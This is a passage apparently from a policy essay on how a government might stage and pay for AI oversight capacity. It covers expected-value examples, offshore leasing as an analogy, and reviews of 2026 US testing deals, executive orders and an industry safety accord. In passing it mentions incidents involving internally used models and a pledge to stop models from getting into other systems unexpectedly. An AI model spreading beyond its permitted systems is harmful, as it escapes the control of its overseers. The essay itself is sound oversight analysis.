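Suppose a restriction has a 55% chance of success if countries can check on each other and a 5% chance if they can't, and that the two cases are equally likely. The average is still 30%. A government that buys everything at once expects a net gain of $7.5 billion. If it spends $0.2 billion on research first, it learns which case is true. If countries can check on each other, the capacity brings in $22 billion and the remaining parts cost $4.3 billion, for a gain of $17.7 billion. If they can't, it would bring in only $2 billion, so the government stops. The expected value of doing the research first is 0.5 × 17.7 − 0.2, or about $8.65 billion.

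That calculation assumes the research takes no time. If everything else waits a year for the results, the government loses a tenth of the gain in the good case, and the expected value falls to 7.55, hardly better than buying everything at once. To avoid the delay, the government could start the slow, cheap parts during the research. If spending $0.8 billion on reporting and staff that year is enough to prevent the delay, the plan is worth 8.25 even if the money is wasted in the bad case. Some of it wouldn't be, since the staff would still be useful for other work.

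Offshore leasing shows that a law can set up stages like these. The Interior Department first draws up a five-year programme, then sells leases, then reviews a company's plan to explore, and finally reviews its plan to produce oil. Each review is more specific than the last. But as the judges in *Jewell* noted, companies and local governments make long-term plans as soon as the first stage is complete, so even an early stage becomes harder to abandon. The same would probably happen with an AI agency, whose staff and suppliers would have reasons to want the next stage.

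A government should order the stages so that each one produces evidence on whether it needs the next. Winter and Bullock would begin with reports and published safety policies and add audits once those work. Reports show how often accidents happen, which helps a government decide whether it needs testers. Testers can then find out whether models are dangerous enough to need a power to halt them. New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation reaches a similar view from a review of the economics in *Artificial intelligence*, and recommends adaptive rules over fixed ones because some harms from AI may be irreversible. Gibson and Tang add that officials have to be willing to reopen a decision when new information comes in. Otherwise the government will end up buying every stage, whatever the evidence shows.

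One exception is the power to halt training, which may take too long to pass if legislators wait for the testers' results. They could pass it early but have it take effect only when an independent body confirms that the staff and tests are in place.

### What the United States has bought so far

The United States has a small part of the capacity in the testing row. In May 2026 its testing body signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). The June executive order on voluntary testing encouraged companies to give the government 30 days of access before release. *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (Washington Technology, 2026) reports that earlier drafts had said 90. If officials need three months to act on a warning, 30 days of access isn't enough. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly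 release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in August the White House went through its method for evaluating models with the companies but wouldn't publish it. Outsiders therefore can't judge how good the tests are.

Capacity can also disappear. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) notes that the June order closely resembles a requirement the same administration revoked in January 2025, though the old version was mandatory. A government that lets its capacity lapse for 17 months pays some of the cost twice and has no protection in between.

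The table leaves out the White House accord of 29 September because the accord's controls and audits belong to the companies. Company boards also have a part in overseeing them (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported at the time that the White House was considering making these measures binding. At the signing, however, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

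By 3 December the accord included dates but was not legally binding. Besides hiring auditors, the companies promised to announce by the end of the year how they would stop models from getting into other systems unexpectedly. According to the White House, as quoted by CNA, they "will aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027.

The accord costs the government almost nothing. If it adds even a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of success, it is worth $100 million in the base example. But it would be a bad bargain if it persuaded officials to put off building the rest of the capacity, since delaying the full capacity by a year loses about $1.2 billion. Also, an auditor's warning to a company board doesn't reach the government until someone passes it on.

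Outside evaluators who work inside the companies would be more useful than an audit. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting them, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match him. These evaluators could see models that a company uses only internally, where several of this year's incidents began. But both commitments are voluntary, and their value to a government depends on whom the evaluators may tell about what they find. A rule letting them and the accord's auditors report serious dangers directly to the government's own testers would cost very little, and would make this private safeguard a first piece of standby capacity.
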